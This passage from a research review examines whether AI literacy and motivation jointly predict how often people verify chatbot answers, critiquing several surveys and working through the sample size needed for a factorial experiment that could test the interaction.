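The size of the correlations also makes it doubtful that checking fully explains why the scale predicted accuracy. The scale's correlation was about 0.25 with accuracy and about 0.15 with reported checking. If the scale predicted accuracy only through reported checking, its correlation with accuracy could not be the larger of the two. The gap might be chance, since there were only 191 people, and one question is a rough measure of checking. Still, nothing in these results shows that checking was the main reason the scale predicted accuracy.

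### What the scale leaves out

None of the 13 statements tests what a person knows about AI. Lau and colleagues name the lack of an AI literacy measure as a limitation and suggest that later studies compare their scale with tests such as GLAT. Without such a measure, they could not tell whether high scorers did better because they knew more about AI, or whether knowledge helped only those who were motivated.

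The motivation statements also cover only part of epistemic motivation. They measure whether people want to understand AI, not whether they are willing to make an effort to get things right. A nurse who double-checks every dose a chatbot gives her but has no interest in how language models work would score lower than someone who reads about new models every evening but never looks anything up.

Using the total score is also a problem because it combines checking with one of its supposed causes. The nurse might score 5 for verification, 2 for motivation and 3 for reflection, and the enthusiast 2, 5 and 3. Both would get a total score of 3.33, the mean of the three. Any link between the total score and reported checking also exists partly because people who say they usually check tend to say they checked today. Even with this overlap, the link was weak.

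The verification part also covers more than behaviour. One statement is that checking is important, and another is only that the person sometimes consults other sources or experts. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could honestly agree with both.

### Surveys with both factors

*GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* (Guo, 2026) reports the clearest interaction in the predicted direction. It surveyed 401 students in China, who rated their own generative AI literacy, how much a purchase mattered to them (consumer involvement), and how overloaded with information they felt when shopping with AI. Involvement is a reasonable stand-in for motivation in a particular situation, and resembles L in the shopkeeper's inequality.

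Students with higher literacy felt less overloaded, and the difference was larger among more involved students (standardised interaction = −0.147, p = .002). Each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with 0.19 standard deviations less overload for students one standard deviation below average in involvement, and 0.48 less for those one standard deviation above average.

This is the pattern we would expect if the claim were true, but feeling overloaded is not a measure of checking. A shopper who looks up every claim may feel far more overloaded than one who accepts the chatbot's first recommendation. Some of the overload questions were also about people's ability to process information, so a generally confident student would tend to rate herself high on literacy and low on overload. Guo didn't require participants to have bought anything with AI's help, so some may have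 been imagining the situation.

By contrast, a second survey found a correlation of only 0.20 between need for cognition and self-rated AI literacy. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, questioned 452 students at a Chinese university twice, four weeks apart, measuring need for cognition in the first round and AI literacy in the second. If motivation leads people to learn about AI, as in one of the four causal accounts, the link is either weak or hard to see in self-ratings.

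Kong and colleagues tested AI literacy together with the wish to use AI to avoid difficult work, which is a different kind of motivation from need for cognition. Their outcome was problematic use, measured with statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using Generative AI". Students who wanted to avoid difficulty reported more problematic use, and the link was stronger among those with low AI literacy (0.42) than among those with high literacy (0.18), with an interaction of −0.12 (p = .021). The study did not directly test an interaction between need for cognition and literacy.

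In this study, AI literacy mattered most for the students who least wanted to make an effort, but the claim about checking predicts that literacy should do little for such people. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* reports a similar pattern for another outcome. People who had stopped monitoring their own thinking produced lower-quality innovation, but the difference was smaller among those with high AI literacy (p = .006). In both studies, literacy seems to make up for a lack of engagement rather than help only people who are engaged. Neither result refutes the claim, because a student can keep her use of AI under control and still never check an answer.

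The third survey measured something closer to checking but didn't test the relevant interaction. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) sorted 382 students at a US university by how they used AI for writing. "Strategic" students (34%) used it deliberately and evaluated its output. "Instrumental" students (31%) gave it limited jobs such as rephrasing, "Dialogic" students (30%) developed text with it over several rounds, and "Dependent" students (4.5%) handed work over to it with little oversight.

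Each extra point of self-rated AI literacy, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of being Dependent instead of Strategic by 0.11. This large estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.37, because only 17 students were Dependent. The measures also overlap. A student who believes that she checks carefully would agree with both a literacy statement about being able to detect errors in AI content and a Strategic statement about verifying facts in AI text against authoritative sources.

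In Hossain's survey, motivation means expecting to do well with AI and finding it useful or enjoyable. This kind of motivation is a reason to use AI more, and it could discourage checking. Each extra point of motivation roughly doubled the odds of being in one of the other three groups instead of the Strategic one. Hossain tested 13 interactions, but each paired reliance on AI with literacy, beliefs about AI's value or past experience, and none paired literacy with motivation.

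| Study | People | Motivation | Outcome | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 401 | How much a purchase matters | Feeling overloaded | Literacy helps more when motivation is high |
| Kong and colleagues | 452 | Wish to avoid difficult work | Problematic use | Literacy helps more when motivation is low |
| Hossain | 382 | Valuing AI and expecting to do well with it | Type of reliance | Literacy × motivation not among the 13 tests |

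All three relied on self-rated literacy, which was a poor guide to tested literacy in the engineering study by Liu and colleagues.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy checked AI answers more (a standardised link of 0.33). Literacy did not significantly change how an AI's apparent social intelligence affected people in any of five tests, but the study was not designed to detect such interactions.

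### Reported and observed checking

Studies measure "checking" in at least four ways. Du asked students whether they intended to check. Liu and colleagues asked how often students usually check, from "never" to "almost every time". Lau and colleagues asked how much people had checked in a task they had just finished. Only *The Decision to Verify* recorded the websites that people opened.

The difference between reported and actual checking matters more for an interaction than for a simple average. People who care about being right and know that AI makes mistakes are also the most likely to know that they ought to check. Suppose everyone checks 40% of answers, but people with both motivation and knowledge say they check 55%, while everyone else reports accurately. A survey would then find an interaction of 15 percentage points even though all the groups behave the same.

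A log of the websites people visit doesn't capture careful reading or thinking, so it helps to record their final decisions too. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) describes a study in which students answered questions on both AI literacy and need for cognition. The study also measured how often they followed a programming assistant's helpful recommendations and rejected its misleading ones. This measure can distinguish good judgement from blanket suspicion, but it doesn't show whether students looked anything up. The need-for-cognition questions were about programming problems, so they may partly measure how much a student likes programming.

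### An experiment that varies both factors

A direct test of both would randomly assign people to get a bonus for accuracy, a lesson about AI, both, or neither. Everyone would answer the same questions with help from the same chatbot, which would give some wrong answers. The researchers would record which of the chatbot's answers people accepted and what they looked up using a search tool on the study's page.

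The bonus should reward correct final answers. Holstein and colleagues paid people for working without the AI. That suited their question, but here it would reward ignoring the AI's answer as much as checking it. People should not learn how they did until the end, because feedback would make it harder to isolate the effect of the bonus, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

The lesson should cover where chatbots tend to go wrong and how to check a claim quickly. People without the lesson could watch something equally long about the history of AI, like the control group in Fan and colleagues' trial. Fan and colleagues also asked a factual question about how developers train language models, to confirm that the tutorial had taught people something. In this experiment, such questions should come after the task, because asking about AI's mistakes beforehand could prompt everyone to check.

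Holstein and colleagues argue that the solution to overreliance is changing incentives, not training people. This design would test that claim. If they are right, the lesson should add little whether or not people earn a bonus.

Suppose people in the four groups check the following shares of answers. The numbers are invented, but not unreasonable.

| | No lesson | Lesson | Effect of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
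| No bonus | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Bonus | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 15 − 5, or 10 percentage points. If the effects of the bonus and the lesson just added together, people with both would check 45% of answers, not 55%.

### How many people it would need

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If the outcome is whether each person checks one particular answer, the number of people needed in each group is

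n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. d is the interaction, here 0.10. S adds up p × (1 − p) for the four groups, where p is the share who check:

S = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.925

n = 7.84 × 0.925/0.01 ≈ 725

The experiment would therefore need about 725 people per group, or 2,900 in all.

Detecting the lesson's average effect, which is also 10 points (halfway between 5 and 15), would take only about 725 people in total. Detecting the interaction requires four times as many people because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the sample. A trial with 725 people could therefore show convincingly that a lesson increases checking but leave open whether it does so mainly among motivated people. If the interaction were only 5 points, the experiment would need about 11,600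 people.

The next table shows the chance of detecting the 10-point interaction with samples the size of those in some existing studies, divided equally among the four groups. These studies had different designs and mostly different outcomes, so the table compares only their sample sizes.

| Study | People | Per group | Chance of detecting 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, fact-checking task | 191 | 48 | 11% |
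| *The Decision to Verify* | 199 | 50 | 11% |
| Hossain | 382 | 96 | 17% |
| Guo | 401 | 100 | 18% |
| Kong and colleagues | 452 | 113 | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,206 | 302 | 44% |
| The experiment above | 2,900 | 725 | 80% |

With 401 people, the estimated interaction would have to be at least about 19 points to be statistically significant. If the true interaction were 10 points, the experiment would detect it only when chance nearly doubled the estimate. A finding of no interaction would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists, and a significant finding could exaggerate its size.

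Hossain calculated that 395 students would be enough to detect a small interaction. That is far fewer than 2,900 because "small" there follows a common convention and means about 2% of the variation in the outcome, while an interaction of 10 points would account for only about 0.26% of the variation in whether people check. An interaction of 10 points would still matter in practice, because a lesson would be three times as effective for people with a bonus as for people without one.

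A survey that measured the two factors instead of assigning them would also introduce measurement error. The literacy test used by Liu and colleagues had a reliability of 0.72, where 1 would mean no random error, and the need-for-cognition scale used by Kong and colleagues had a reliability of 0.91. The reliability of the interaction is roughly the product of the two, about 0.66. A survey would therefore need about 50% more people to detect an interaction that explained the same share of the variation before measurement error.

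Giving each person more questions would help less if most people check every answer or none, as they did in *The Decision to Verify*. If a person's decisions on any two answers had a correlation of 0.75, asking each person ten questions instead of one would reduce the number of people needed only from 2,900 to about 2,250. At a correlation of 0.3, it would fall to about 1,070. A pilot study could estimate the correlation before the full study.

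An online experiment could recruit even 2,900 people, as Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 for theirs. Dropouts could be a bigger obstacle, as they were in *The Decision to Verify*. Building the search tool into the study's page would help, because people wouldn't have to install a browser extension. If a fifth of participants still dropped out or gave unusable data, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,625 to end up with 2,900.
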